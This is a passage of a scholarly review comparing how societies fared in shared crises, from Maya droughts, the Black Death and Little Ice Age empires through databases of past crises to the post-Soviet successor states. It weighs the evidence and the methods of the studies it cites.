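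The predictability of rain may matter more to a farming society than the average amount. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed 1,600 years of seasons from a mineral deposit in a cave in Belize. It found that the timing of the rains became much less predictable between 700 and 800, a century that also brought severe drought, and that Maya institutions began to disintegrate in this period. Maya farmers burned their fields in the dry season and planted shortly before the rains. They could plan for a short wet season if they expected it, but rains that started at an unexpected time could ruin the crop.

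A more detailed record exists for the north. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, sampled a stalagmite that had grown by one visible layer a year. They took about a dozen samples from each layer, which was about a millimeter thick. Because the oxygen isotopes in the rock vary with rainfall, they could identify each year's wet season and check whether it was abnormally dry. They found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season failed for at least three years in a row. The longest lasted 13 years, from about 929 to 942, whereas the longest in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten.

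The northern cities of Uxmal and Chichén Itzá fared differently in these droughts. Uxmal stood in fertile hills without accessible groundwater, so its people relied on cisterns and reservoirs. Its dated inscriptions run only from 895 to 907, and its political system probably ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. The older part of Chichén Itzá, about 94 km east of the cave, also declined during the droughts, but a newer part flourished until late in the tenth century. The city collected tribute from much of Yucatán, which may have softened local crop failures. It also benefited from a period of less frequent drought, with only three multiyear droughts between 942 and 1022, more than ten years apart. Chichén Itzá declined between about 1025 and 1050, during another long drought, roughly 75 to 100 years after Uxmal.

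The stalagmite's dates are accurate to within six years, which is excellent for this period but not precise enough to establish the order of events. Uxmal's last inscription, from 907, falls between a drought that ended in 905 and one that began in 912. A dating error of two years in one direction or five in the other would put the inscription inside a drought. The end of monument building also doesn't prove that people left, and James and colleagues acknowledge that archaeologists still dispute the chronology of both cities. Their record can't explain why the south failed before the north, because it starts in 871, when the southern decline was already well under way.

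### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 is relatively easy to date because chroniclers and clerks often recorded the month it arrived. Its death toll is harder to establish, since detailed records survive mostly from a few regions, such as England and parts of Italy. Historians long applied death rates from these regions to the rest of the continent.

Adam Izdebski and a large team of ecologists and historians tested whether the Black Death was equally deadly across Europe in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity in mortality during the Black Death pandemic* (2022). Medieval farming needed a lot of labor, so they reasoned that if half the people in a district died, the survivors could not have worked all its fields, and shrubs and trees would have taken over some of them. The team compared pollen from layers of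 lake and wetland mud laid down in the century before the plague and the century after it, using 1,634 samples from 261 sites. Farming declined sharply in Scandinavia, France, southwestern Germany, central Italy and Greece. It held steady or expanded in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe.

This is strong evidence that the damage was uneven, but pollen records land use, and deaths can only be inferred from it. A district that lost many people and then attracted settlers could look as if the plague had spared it. The pollen also can't show whether a region escaped because the disease barely spread there or because its people coped better. That distinction matters for explaining uneven collapse, because the first reflects exposure and the second reflects sensitivity and adaptive capacity.

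Stuart Borsch's *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) compares two countries that each lost a very large share of their people to the plague. Both lived mainly from farming, and Borsch estimates that their economies had been roughly similar in size before the plague. By 1500 England had recovered, while Egypt was in long decline.

Borsch attributes the difference to landholding. English lords lived in the countryside and had to compete for scarce tenants, which pushed rents down and wages up. Hoyer and colleagues also list higher wages for some laborers among the plague's effects in Europe. In Egypt, the land was held by the Mamluks, a ruling caste of soldiers based mostly in Cairo. Because they held their estates only temporarily and acted together against the peasants, they had little reason to make concessions or invest in the land. With fewer workers to maintain the dikes and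 canals, the irrigation system decayed and harvests shrank. Egypt declined despite the natural advantages of the Nile valley, which Butzer credits with helping it recover from earlier crises.

Neither England nor Egypt collapsed in the sense of losing the capacity to keep order and feed people. The Mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, more than a century and a half after the plague. The comparison is therefore about recovery. English manors kept detailed annual accounts, but the Egyptian figures are patchier.

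### China and the Ottoman Empire in the Little Ice Age

Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, similar hazards did far more damage in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this partly to the decline of the state granaries. Eighteenth-century officials used them to move food to people who needed it, but by the nineteenth century corruption and neglect had weakened the system. A larger population was also living on limited land, so each failed harvest did more harm. The Taiping Rebellion, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history, lasted from 1850 to 1864. The dynasty did not fall until 1911, more than half a century after the rebellion began.

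Comparing two periods in the same country removes most differences of geography, unlike a comparison between Egypt and Greece. The dating is also more secure than in the other three cases, because officials recorded droughts, famines and rebellions year by year. But much else changed in a hundred years, including the pressure from Britain and other foreign powers. The loss of the granaries may also have been as much a symptom of the state's decline as a cause. A government running out of money and honest officials will probably lose its granaries too, and repairing them alone might not have saved the state.

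The Ottoman Empire went through a comparable crisis earlier. In the 1590s the eastern Mediterranean had its longest drought in six centuries. Harvests failed, disease spread, and local elites led a series of revolts, the Celâlî Rebellions, while the empire was fighting wars abroad. Parts of the empire, especially in Anatolia, lost half their people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s. Yet the state put down the rebellions and remained a major power. China's Ming dynasty, which preceded the Qing, faced a similar combination of cold, famine, epidemics and revolt, and fell in 1644.

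Unlike the late Qing, the Ottomans kept their irrigation and relief systems running until conditions improved. Hoyer and colleagues also argue that the empire survived partly because so many people had died or been displaced. The survivors had more land and food per head, which eased the pressure on the state.

The Ottoman Empire survived the crisis, but for a village in Anatolia that had lost its food supply, its safety and half its people, the crisis was a local collapse. Recording one outcome for each state hides these differences, as would a forecast that gives each country a single score.

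### Collapse or transformation

Some scholars object that many of these events were not collapses. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee made this case in *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection of essays written largely in response to Jared Diamond. They argue that total collapse is rare, and that people instead leave failing cities, give up kings who no longer serve them and carry on in other forms. Writers who see only the ruins mistake this for the end of the society. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went further decades earlier, writing that "ancient states and civilizations do not collapse at all", if collapse means the complete end of a political system and its civilization.

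The Bronze Age supports this position. Knapp and Manning prefer "decline" to "collapse" for many places, because pottery, religious practices and building styles often continued. They cite the archaeologist Cyprian Broodbank, who describes the troubles of the palaces as "the birth pangs of a new social and economic order". Kings lost control of trade to smaller, more flexible merchants. The end of a palace may not have been a disaster for people who had spent their lives supplying it.

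Cline answers that Eisenstadt's claim is false for the Hittites and the Mycenaeans, whose political systems did end completely. He also objects on moral grounds, arguing that speaking only of transformation or transition plays down the misery of the people who lived through it. The letters about hunger from Ugarit support him, as does indirect evidence from Yucatán. James and colleagues cite estimates that famines after droughts in the colonial period killed 20 to 50% of the Indigenous Maya. Colonial rule probably made those famines worse, so the figures can't be applied directly to the ninth century, but they show that drought in Yucatán could kill very large numbers of people.

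Much of the dispute arises because researchers are looking at different things. A surviving language or pottery style shows that some people lived and taught their children, but it can't be used to work out how many others starved. The collapse of a city may also have been an adaptation for the families who left, if they moved somewhere with better rain.

Cline's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of words. He puts the southern Canaanites in his lowest category because no people of that name appears after the Bronze Age. But some of his colleagues think the Israelites, Moabites and their neighbors were Canaanites who had changed their way of life. If so, Cline says, he would move the southern Canaanites up to category two, which is nearly the best outcome. The change would not reflect any new evidence about whether they had enough to eat.

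### Unequal exposure and chosen cases

All four comparisons support the view that a shared crisis can have very unequal results. They are much weaker evidence of the reasons, because the societies were seldom equally exposed. Egypt's fields depended on a river fed by rain far to the south, while Hittite farmers needed rain on the fields themselves. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá had the same climate but different access to groundwater, and Chichén Itzá's best years came after the worst droughts had ended. Some of what looks like resilience in these cases may be the result of milder weather or a better location.

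There are also too many possible explanations for so few societies. Kemp and Cline identify a different source of resilience for each survivor they examine. The Hittite successor states had a loose, almost feudal structure, so parts could survive without the center. Assyria turned from trade to conquest. Egypt had varied land, some of which escaped the drought. The Phoenicians expanded overseas. Each explanation is plausible but rests on one case, so none has been tested. The Hittite empire fell even though it had the same loose structure that supposedly saved its successors.

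The outcomes also depended on one another. The Phoenicians prospered partly because Ugarit was gone, and Assyria grew by taking over weakened neighbors. Regions can't all succeed this way at once, because the strategy depends on others having collapsed. If Ugarit had survived, the Phoenicians might have remained minor traders, and historians would now be explaining why they failed to rise.

Finally, scholars and journalists pick dramatic cases. Middleton describes hearing a BBC news report of two or three minutes which said that drought explained the Maya collapse, a process that took two centuries. Few people write books about droughts that governments handled well. Yet Hoyer and colleagues name several states that overcame major droughts, including the Mughal Empire in South Asia, Ptolemaic Egypt and the Ashikaga shogunate in Japan. Other governments, such as the Tang dynasty in China and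 the Romanovs in Russia, fell without any obvious environmental stress. A list of famous collapses leaves out the droughts that states survived, so we can't use it to tell how often drought leads to collapse. Hoyer and colleagues argue that finding out requires studying all, or at least many, of the societies that a climate shock reached.

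## Statistical studies of many past societies

Several teams have tried to avoid relying on famous cases by comparing data on many societies. They record the same few facts about each one, such as how long it lasted or whether it had a civil war, and then look for traits associated with better outcomes. This method loses detail because it reduces each complex event to one row of a table. Most of these studies report some trait that made societies more durable, but the largest collection of past crises shows little pattern in their outcomes. If that also holds for future crises, nobody could forecast which regions would fail first.

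### The Crisis Database

In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) describe the Crisis Database, a collection of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. They define a crisis as a period of high stress in which unrest or institutional failure was increasing compared with previous generations, whether or not it ended in disaster.

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarizes the detailed numbers from an earlier version of the study. The team began with 250 crises and dropped 82 because the records were too sparse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries. About half involved a civil war. Only about 5% led to some kind of collapse, which would be eight or nine cases.

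The researchers score each crisis against a list of possible consequences. The data file that Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) published with *Navigating polycrisis* has 13 of them (later versions have 15), including epidemics, uprisings, civil war, conquest, the assassination of a ruler and collapse. Coders mark each one as present, absent, inferred to be present, inferred to be absent, or unknown. A crisis's severity is the number of consequences it had.

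These consequences were highly variable and uncorrelated with one another. Knowing that a crisis brought an epidemic, for example, gives almost no indication of whether it also brought a civil war. Background facts about the society were little better as predictors. In their 2024 preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues report that territorial size, religion, administrative size and historical date were among the properties that did not predict the set of consequences. Severity did not differ between world regions either, according to Jehn, which counts against the idea that some parts of the world are permanently more prone to bad crises.

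If the consequences are unrelated, the severity score is hard to interpret. An assassination and a collapse each add one point, so two crises with the same score may have nothing in common. Jehn notes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, but adding up a dozen unrelated yes-or-no answers produces the same shape, as adding up coin tosses does, so the peak in the middle doesn't represent a typical crisis.

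Crises in the second half of a state's life were slightly more severe, and those in regions where most people followed a major world religion were slightly milder. The clearest pattern was that reforms, such as a wider right to vote or new public goods, followed 65% of crises with a revolution and 23% of those without one. Part of this gap may come from the definitions, because the team counts an uprising as a revolution only if it seeks to create new political institutions.

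The main weakness of these studies is that coders must turn patchy evidence into fixed categories. Seshat's *crisis consequences*, a page of the database's records, notes that disease may have contributed to the thirteenth-century abandonment of Cahokia, a large Native American city near modern St. Louis, but that no definitive evidence exists. A coder must choose between "inferred present" and "unknown", and two coders could reasonably disagree.

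Even the dates of a crisis depend on researchers' choices. In 2023 Hoyer's team dated England's Chartist crisis, a period of mass protest for the vote and better working conditions, to 1838–1857. In 2025 an overlapping team dated it to 1819–1838. Only the 2025 dates include the Peterloo riot of 1819, in which the authorities killed a number of protesters. Dating a crisis must be harder for the Bronze Age, which lacks the excellent records of nineteenth-century England.

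### Four crises that ended mildly

The later dates for England come from *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which compares the pattern across the whole database to a ginkgo leaf. Much the same structural pressures build up before most crises (the narrow stem), but the outcomes range from a palace coup to the end of the state (the broad leaf). France was at the severe end during its sixteenth-century Wars of Religion, when more than 3 million people died of disease, hunger or violence and the ruling dynasty fell. The Medang Kingdom of eighth-century Indonesia was at the mild end, as rival families of different religions competed for power with little fighting.

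The researchers looked closely at four cases in which serious unrest did not lead to disaster: the early Roman Republic, England in the Chartist period, Russia under Alexander II and his successors, and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century.

Rome's crisis began in 494 BCE, when ordinary citizens, the plebeians, withdrew to a hill outside the city to protest rents, taxes and military service. Over the next two centuries, the ruling patricians responded by redistributing farmland, forgiving debts, ending bondage for debtors and creating an office, the tribune, to represent the plebeians. In 287 BCE the plebeian assemblies gained the power to make law, and more than a century passed without another major popular revolt.

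Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to three circumstances. Rome was at war in almost every decade, so the patricians needed plebeian soldiers. Enough patricians were willing and able to pass reforms. Conquest also supplied new farmland for a growing population. This farmland came at the expense of Rome's neighbors, as did Assyria's recovery after the Bronze Age.

The solution was also temporary. In 133 BCE, after expansion had slowed, a group of senators murdered the tribune Tiberius Gracchus in a quarrel over much the same problems of land and debt. More than a century of sporadic war followed. Whether Rome averted a crisis or postponed it by 150 years depends on the end date chosen for the analysis.

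*Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, a policy brief by Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), draws advice from the four cases. It recommends that governments reduce inequality and strengthen the state's ability to tax and administer, and that elites give up some short-term gains for long-term stability. This may be good advice, but the team chose the cases because they ended well, so the study can't show whether other governments tried the same reforms and fell anyway. Rome may also have been in less danger than it seems. Structural-demographic theory expects three pressures before a crisis, and Hoyer and colleagues concede that one of them, a shortage of state money, was apparently absent there.

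The brief includes one failure for contrast, Mamluk Egypt. Its rulers responded to floods and plague in the fourteenth century by spending heavily on monuments. Hoyer and colleagues report that civil war and the assassination of a sultan followed, and that the empire collapsed "not long after." But the Mamluks ruled for more than a century and a half after the plague, and if that counts as "not long after," so does the time between Rome's reforms and the return of its troubles.

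### Frequent downturns and faster recovery

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies of 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, and found 154 population downturns over 30,000 years. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates as evidence of past population. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and seeds from old settlements, and each test gives a range of probable years. Researchers add up the ranges for a whole region to get a curve that is high in periods with many dated remains. They assume that more people leave more remains, so the curve should roughly follow the population. Riris and colleagues compared each region's curve with a model of steady exponential growth and counted a downturn wherever the curve fell clearly below it.

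They gave every downturn two scores. Suppose the curve starts at b, falls to a low point x and has reached e when the downturn ends. Then

resistance = 1 − 2(b − x) / (b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x) / ((b − x) + |b − e|) − 1

A resistance of 1 means no loss, and 0 means total loss. A resilience of 1 means a full recovery, and 0 means none. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 scores about 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience.

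Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns came more often. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience, a strong result for archaeology. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors of hard times learned about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge, although they call this speculation. If they are right, a region with a history of repeated crises may be better prepared than one that has been calm for centuries.

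Some of the link between frequency and resistance may, however, come from how Riris and colleagues calculate frequency. They divide a downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's own duration, rather than dividing the number of downturns by the length of the record, as one would expect. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 6 if it lasted 500. Brief downturns score as frequent almost automatically, and they also give a population less time to shrink, which may make it look more resistant.

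The resilience score has a different flaw, which is that it penalizes any distance from the starting level, including growth beyond it. A population that ends at 110 gets the same 0.6 as one that ends at 90, and one that rebounds to 150 gets a negative score. The Central China Plains, the Caribbean and the Korean Peninsula had unusually low resilience scores largely for this reason. There, 39% of downturns had negative scores, but Riris and colleagues infer that people in these regions recovered faster than the norm.

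Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted long enough to enter the sample, is a further problem. A population that died out or left for good can't have any more downturns, so a region with a long series of them is one to which people kept returning, whether or not people learned anything from the earlier ones. Riris and colleagues also left out regions where earlier studies had found no downturns, and some of those may have been the most resilient.

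### What radiocarbon dates can measure

The curves measure population only indirectly. A dip could mean that people died, moved away, or began to live in ways that left fewer remains. The most common cultural cause that Riris and colleagues recorded was a change in how people moved around, which accounted for 20 downturns. Deaths may not have risen in those cases. They found no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns.

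The number of dates also depends on archaeologists' habits. If excavators can date a site from its pottery or inscriptions, they have less reason to pay for radiocarbon tests, so a well-documented period can look empty. *Collapse and continuity* reports an apparent shortage of people in the northern Fertile Crescent between about 3,550 and 3,150 years ago, but warns that it may result from research biases. Heavy sampling of a single site can make a period look more populated than it was. Riris and colleagues reduced that problem by pooling dates from the same site that were within 50 years of each other.

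Converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years also adds errors, because the conversion is more precise for some periods than for others. As a result, two populations with identical histories can end up with different curves. Riris and colleagues consider these errors unlikely to be systematic, so the errors should blur a real pattern more often than they create a false one. Researchers can use these curves to compare how regions fared over generations, but can't use them to distinguish a collapse that took two years from one that took twenty, or to test the claim that some regions would fail within months.

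### Whether states become fragile with age

Researchers can study states with known dates the way demographers study human mortality. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) did this for premodern states by calculating how many of those that had reached a given age ended soon afterward. If states ended purely through bad luck, such as an earthquake or a brilliant enemy general, the risk of ending would be the same at every age.

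According to a Washington State University press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the study covered 324 states over five millennia. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. The pattern was similar in Europe and in the early civilizations of the Americas. Some states lasted for millennia, whereas hardly any humans live much beyond 100, because their risk of dying doubles every six or seven years.

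The average risk of ending could level off after states' first 200 years even if surviving states have not learned to cope, because fragile states tend to end sooner and leave the robust ones behind. In an invented example, 50 of 100 new states are fragile, with a 50% risk of ending in any century, and 50 are robust, with a 10% risk. In the first century, 30 of the 100 end. In the second, 17 of the remaining 70 end, or 24%, because many of the fragile ones are already gone. In the third, 19% of those remaining end. The average risk falls although no state has become safer. Among real states, each one's own risk could keep rising while the average stays flat.

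This sorting of strong states from weak ones can only lower the average risk, so it can't explain the rise over the first two centuries, but missing records could. Suppose that 1,000 states all face a constant risk of 30% per century. In the first century 300 end, and in the second 210 of the remaining 700 do. If half of the 300 short-lived states left no trace for historians to find, the recorded risk would be 150 out of 850, or about 18%, in the first century and 30% in the second, so risk would seem to rise with age even though it was constant. The Washington State and journal summaries do not give the size of any such gap in the records, but a kingdom that lasted fifteen years had less chance to build monuments and stamp coins than one that lasted three hundred.

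A state can also end without collapsing, as the colonial empires did, and Scheffer and colleagues list conquest and coups among the immediate causes of a state's end. In a University of Exeter press release, the researchers say that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Whoever compiles the data must decide whether a reinvented state is still the same one. The Byzantine Empire, for example, can be counted as a new state or as a continuation of the Roman one, and the choice changes the age at which Rome ended.

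Scheffer argues that the mechanisms that destabilized past states still matter today. If so, states of different ages would tend to become vulnerable at different times. But more than half of today's states gained independence after 1945, so their risks would be rising together if the premodern pattern still applied.

### Slow recovery before a break

Researchers can't tell from an average risk by age which particular state is in trouble. To do that, they would need a sign of weakness they can observe in one society over time. One candidate is the loss of resilience that Scheffer and colleagues found among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest.

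Researchers used the beams of old buildings. A beam's outermost ring gives the year in which someone felled the tree, so the number of trees felled each year shows how much people were building between about 500 and 1300 CE. The researchers removed the long-term trend and measured how closely each year's deviation from it resembled the previous year's. The resemblance is stronger when a society recovers slowly, because more of a setback carries over into the next year. A society that makes up half of the remaining setback every year has an eighth of it left after three years, while one that makes up a tenth has 73% left.

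A small model shows why recovery should slow down before a break. Let A be the average attitude in a society, from −1 (everyone is content) to +1 (everyone wants change). Each year

A(this year) = tanh(P + c × A(last year) + random shock),

where P is how serious people think their problems are and c is the pressure to agree with one's neighbors. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. With c set to 2, say, and no serious problems, A settles at −0.96, and 17% of any small disturbance remains after a year. If P rises to 0.4, A is still −0.87, so most people still seem content. But 48% of a disturbance now remains after a year. At a P of about 0.53 the contented state ceases to exist and opinion swings to the other side. Recovery slows visibly long before average opinion moves much.

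The building record showed this pattern before four of the five transformations. Scheffer and colleagues compared the record with 1,000 scrambled versions of each series and estimated the probability of the pattern arising by chance at 0.0038. Bad harvests alone don't explain the transformations. The area suitable for maize dropped sharply in every period, usually without a transformation, and one decline in building began before the great drought of the mid-1100s.

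The exception was the last transformation, in the late thirteenth century, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The signal was erratic in the decades before they left. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this break to severe drought and outside pressure, although the series was also short enough for noise to hide a trend. The method missed the most drastic of the five events. A region brought down by an outside shock may give no such warning, however good the data are.

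Tree-felling is also an indirect measure of discontent, and the researchers picked the dates when construction collapsed by eye from the graph. The result held when they changed the smoothing and the length of the time window. But it is based on a handful of breaks in one region, and few places have the dry climate that preserved its timber.

### Political inclusion and the people who lived through it

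Other studies examine whether the way a society governs itself can protect it. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine compared 33 societies known from archaeology that had faced climate-related disasters. He concluded that societies in which more people took part in politics were more resilient, according to Hegmon and Peeples (2018) in *The human experience of social transformation*. The sample is small, and ruins rarely show who had a say in decisions, so any such comparison depends on how well buildings and artifacts indicate political participation.

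*Navigating polycrisis*, by Hoyer and colleagues, presents similar evidence from a comparison of 26 urban centers in Mesoamerica, the region from central Mexico to northern Central America. Centers whose layout suggested collective government, with shared public spaces and infrastructure, generally stayed at their peak longer.

Their example is Monte Albán, a city founded around 500 BCE on a dry hilltop in the Oaxaca Valley, where it was the leading settlement for more than a thousand years. In its early phases it had no obvious palaces, elite houses were not much larger than ordinary ones, and temples and plazas were open to many people. Larger elite houses and more prominent images of rulers date from after about 800 CE, and the city shrank during the ninth century.

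Drought may have contributed, but other settlements in the valley grew as Monte Albán declined, including some in the valley's driest parts. People fleeing only drought would be unlikely to have moved there. The archaeologists Gary Feinman and Linda Nicholas think many residents "voted with their feet" against growing inequality. But the rise in inequality and the departures were too close in time to confirm this. Inequality may have driven people away, or the people who stayed may have been those with the most to gain from it.

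The correlation across the 26 centers could also reflect reverse causation. A city that flourishes for 800 years has more time to build plazas and waterworks than one that flourishes for 200, so long prosperity could produce the features that archaeologists read as signs of collective government. This objection applies less to Peregrine's comparison, which starts from disasters that struck societies of both kinds.

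None of these measures shows what happened to ordinary people. Hegmon and Peeples studied this in 18 major transformations in the US Southwest and the North Atlantic, only some of which were collapses. They asked experts on each case to judge changes in seven kinds of security that the United Nations uses to describe human welfare: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. The experts answered each question with 1 for yes, 0.75 for more yes than no, 0.25 for more no than yes, or 0 for no.

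Transformations generally made people less secure, including some that were not collapses. This supports Cline's complaint that "transformation" can be too mild a word. Where communities remained strong, other losses tended to be smaller, and flexible habits that allowed small changes may have reduced the need for a large one. Hegmon and Peeples present these relationships as hypotheses. The codes rest on expert judgment, and worsening conditions can lead people to transform their society as well as result from it. Their study suggests that two places could go through the same political collapse with very different amounts of suffering, depending on ties between neighbors, which lists of fallen states don't record.

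### Why the studies seem to disagree

Frequent past crises, youth, quick recovery and broad participation all appear to be signs of a society's strength, but Hoyer and colleagues found the consequences of 168 crises largely unpredictable. These findings differ partly because the studies tried to predict different things.

| Study | Outcome it measured | What went with a better outcome |
|---|---|---|
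| Riris and colleagues | Depth of a population loss and extent of recovery | More frequent downturns |
| *The vulnerability of aging states* | Age at which a state ended | Being less than about 200 years old |
| Scheffer and colleagues on the Pueblo | A sharp drop in building | Quick return to normal after small setbacks |
| Peregrine's 33 societies | Resilience to climate disasters | Political participation |
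| 26 Mesoamerican centers | Length of a city's peak | Collective government |
| Hoyer and colleagues on 168 crises | Which of 13 to 15 consequences occurred | Little that the researchers tested |

The last row is consistent with the others. An old state might be more likely than a young one to fall into crisis, while the form of the crisis depends on who happens to command the army that year. The ginkgo leaf illustrates this pattern. Hoyer and colleagues also study what happens once a crisis has begun. If broad participation helps mostly by preventing crises, a collection of crises will show little of that benefit, even if it includes some near misses.

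The predictors named in the 2024 preprint's summary also don't include political participation. The sizes of a territory and its administration are poor substitutes for it, because an empire and a city-state can both exclude most people from power. A finding that size doesn't matter therefore doesn't weaken Peregrine's result.

Coding choices probably explain some of the rest, because random errors make real relationships look weaker. Suppose two consequences each occur in about half of all crises and have a true correlation of 0.5. If coders get one entry in five wrong for each, the correlation in the data falls to 0.18. Thirteen consequences make 78 pairs, and in a sample of 168 cases about four of those pairs would show a correlation above 0.15 or below −0.15 by chance. A real relationship could easily be mistaken for one of these. Nobody has published an error rate of one in five for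 the Crisis Database, but much of its evidence is as uncertain as the record for Cahokia.

The sample is too small to show whether broad participation moderately reduces the risk of collapse itself. If participation halved the risk and half of the 168 societies had it, one would expect about six collapses among the societies without it and three among those with it. A split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if participation made no difference. The database can therefore rule out a very strong effect on collapse, but not a moderate one, which would still matter a great deal to the people concerned.

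The remaining possibility is that the effects are weak, and some evidence supports it. If aging made states much more fragile, their late crises should be much worse than their early ones, but Jehn reports only a slight difference. He also notes that the theory of secular cycles, in which states rise and fall through recurring phases of growth and conflict, implies that most states should end in a major crisis, yet many ended in minor ones. This result is awkward for Peter Turchin, who developed the theory and co-wrote the Crisis Database study.

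The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different outcomes and use small samples. Riris and colleagues report the strongest-looking result, but an unknown part of its strength comes from their formula. A forecaster could reasonably treat exclusion from politics or slow recovery from small shocks as reasons to worry about a region, but could not use this evidence to predict whether the region would then suffer a coup, a civil war or a famine, or whether its crisis would last one year or a hundred.

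## State breakdown and survival since 1990

For breakdowns since 1990, researchers have yearly output figures, death registers and the start dates of wars, so they can measure how fast a society lost its basic functions and how much its people suffered instead of inferring both from pollen or abandoned houses. The end of the Soviet Union offers the best comparison because it affected fifteen new states at about the same time. Syria, Somalia and Venezuela broke down separately and at very different speeds.

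### One shock, fifteen successor states

The Soviet Union formally ended on 26 December 1991. Its republics had shared a currency, a central plan and a state monopoly on foreign trade. Within about two years nearly all of them had their own currencies, and factories had lost suppliers and customers across the new borders. In every republic with figures for 1992, consumer prices rose at least tenfold that year.

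According to *Stylized Facts from 25 Years of Growth in Transition* (Becker and Olofsgård, 2018), the twelve former Soviet republics outside the Baltic region lost 51% of their output on average. Their output took six years to reach its lowest point and 19 to regain its earlier level. Ten formerly communist countries that later joined the European Union, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, lost 25% and took 11 years to recover.

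These averages hide large differences. The falls in output below are World Bank figures reproduced in Dabrowski's *Thirty years of economic transition in the former Soviet Union*. The recovery times, except Estonia's, come from compounding his yearly growth rates. The changes in income per head, up to about 2019, come from Djankov and Jolevski's *The Post-communist Transition at 30* (2020).

| Country | Fall in output | Years of decline | Years from 1989 until output recovered | Change in income per head | War in the 1990s |
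|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 35% | 5 | About 11 (average for the later EU members) | +224% | None |
| Russia | 40% | 7 | 18 | +53% | In Chechnya |
| Belarus | 35% | 6 | 14 | +155% | None |
| Georgia | 78% | 5 | Not by 2019 | +52% | Civil war and two separatist wars |
| Tajikistan | 50% | 7 | 17 | −1% | Civil war, 1992–1997 |
| Uzbekistan | 18% | 6 | 12 | +166% | None |

Two of these states failed within months. Armed opponents drove Georgia's president out of Tbilisi in January 1992, and civil war broke out in Tajikistan that May. Neither government could keep order across its territory for some years, so both countries collapsed, at least for a time. Estonia and Belarus lost more than a third of their output, but their police and courts kept working and people could still get food. A fall in output therefore measures strain on a society but isn't enough to establish that it collapsed.

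A slower decline did not lead to a better outcome either. Ukraine's economy shrank by about 8.5% a year on average for ten years, which might have given its government time to adapt. Georgia's shrank by about 26% a year for five years. Dabrowski found in *A limping transition* (2023) that Ukraine's income per head was no higher in 2021 than in 1992, while Georgia's was about 3.6 times as high.

That comparison makes Georgia look better than it should, because the country had already lost much of its output by 1992. In 2019 its total output was still about 17% below its 1989 level. Income per head did better because the population shrank, but sources disagree about how much. Djankov and Jolevski put it 52% above the starting level, while an article in The Jordan Times listed Georgia among the countries still below their 1989 level in 2016. Three years of growth at about 5% a year would be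 too little to explain the difference.

In Tajikistan, by contrast, total output recovered in about 2006, but the population had grown so much that income per head in 2019 was still slightly below where it started.

Very deep falls in output also take disproportionately long to reverse. At 5% annual growth, an economy that has lost 18% of its output recovers in about four years, but one that has lost 78% needs about 31, because it must grow to more than four and a half times its reduced size. Even if Georgia and Uzbekistan had both rebuilt at that rate, Georgia would have taken about 27 years longer.

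Some economists doubt that the falls were this deep. Aslund (2001) argues that both communist and post-communist statistics are badly flawed and output everywhere fell much less than people believed. Factory managers under central planning had good reason to overstate production, and new private firms had good reason to hide theirs from the tax office. The figures for Tajikistan are also inconsistent. Its yearly growth rates for 1993 to 1996 compound to a fall of 42%. A total fall of 50% would then mean that the economy shrank by only about 14% in the previous three years, which included the first months of the civil war.

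### Why some republics fell further than others

War is the best-supported explanation for the deepest falls in output. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan, which all had major armed conflicts in the early 1990s, lost 63% of their output on average. The other ten republics lost 42%. Russia is counted among the ten because its war in Chechnya affected only a small part of the country. But Ukraine, which was at peace, lost 59%, more than Tajikistan did in a civil war. Output had also begun to fall before most of the fighting, so hardship may have contributed to the wars too.

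Natural resources made more difference to the recovery than to the fall. Becker and Olofsgård compared the four republics that export large amounts of fuel with the eight non-Baltic republics that don't. The exporters lost 47% of their output and the others 53%. Between 2000 and 2015, when oil prices were mostly high, the exporters grew by 6.8% a year and the others by 5.3%. But oil and gas did not guarantee fast growth. Russia, the largest producer of the group, has had the third-lowest growth per head of the twelve since 1992.

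The effect of economic policy is harder to see. Estonia and Belarus both lost 35% of their output, although their policies differed. Estonia left the ruble in June 1992, tied its new currency to the German mark and balanced its budget. By the end of 1993 its inflation rate was 36%. Belarus kept much of the command economy, and its prices rose by nearly 2,000% in 1993. Latvia reformed about as quickly as Estonia but lost 51% of its output.

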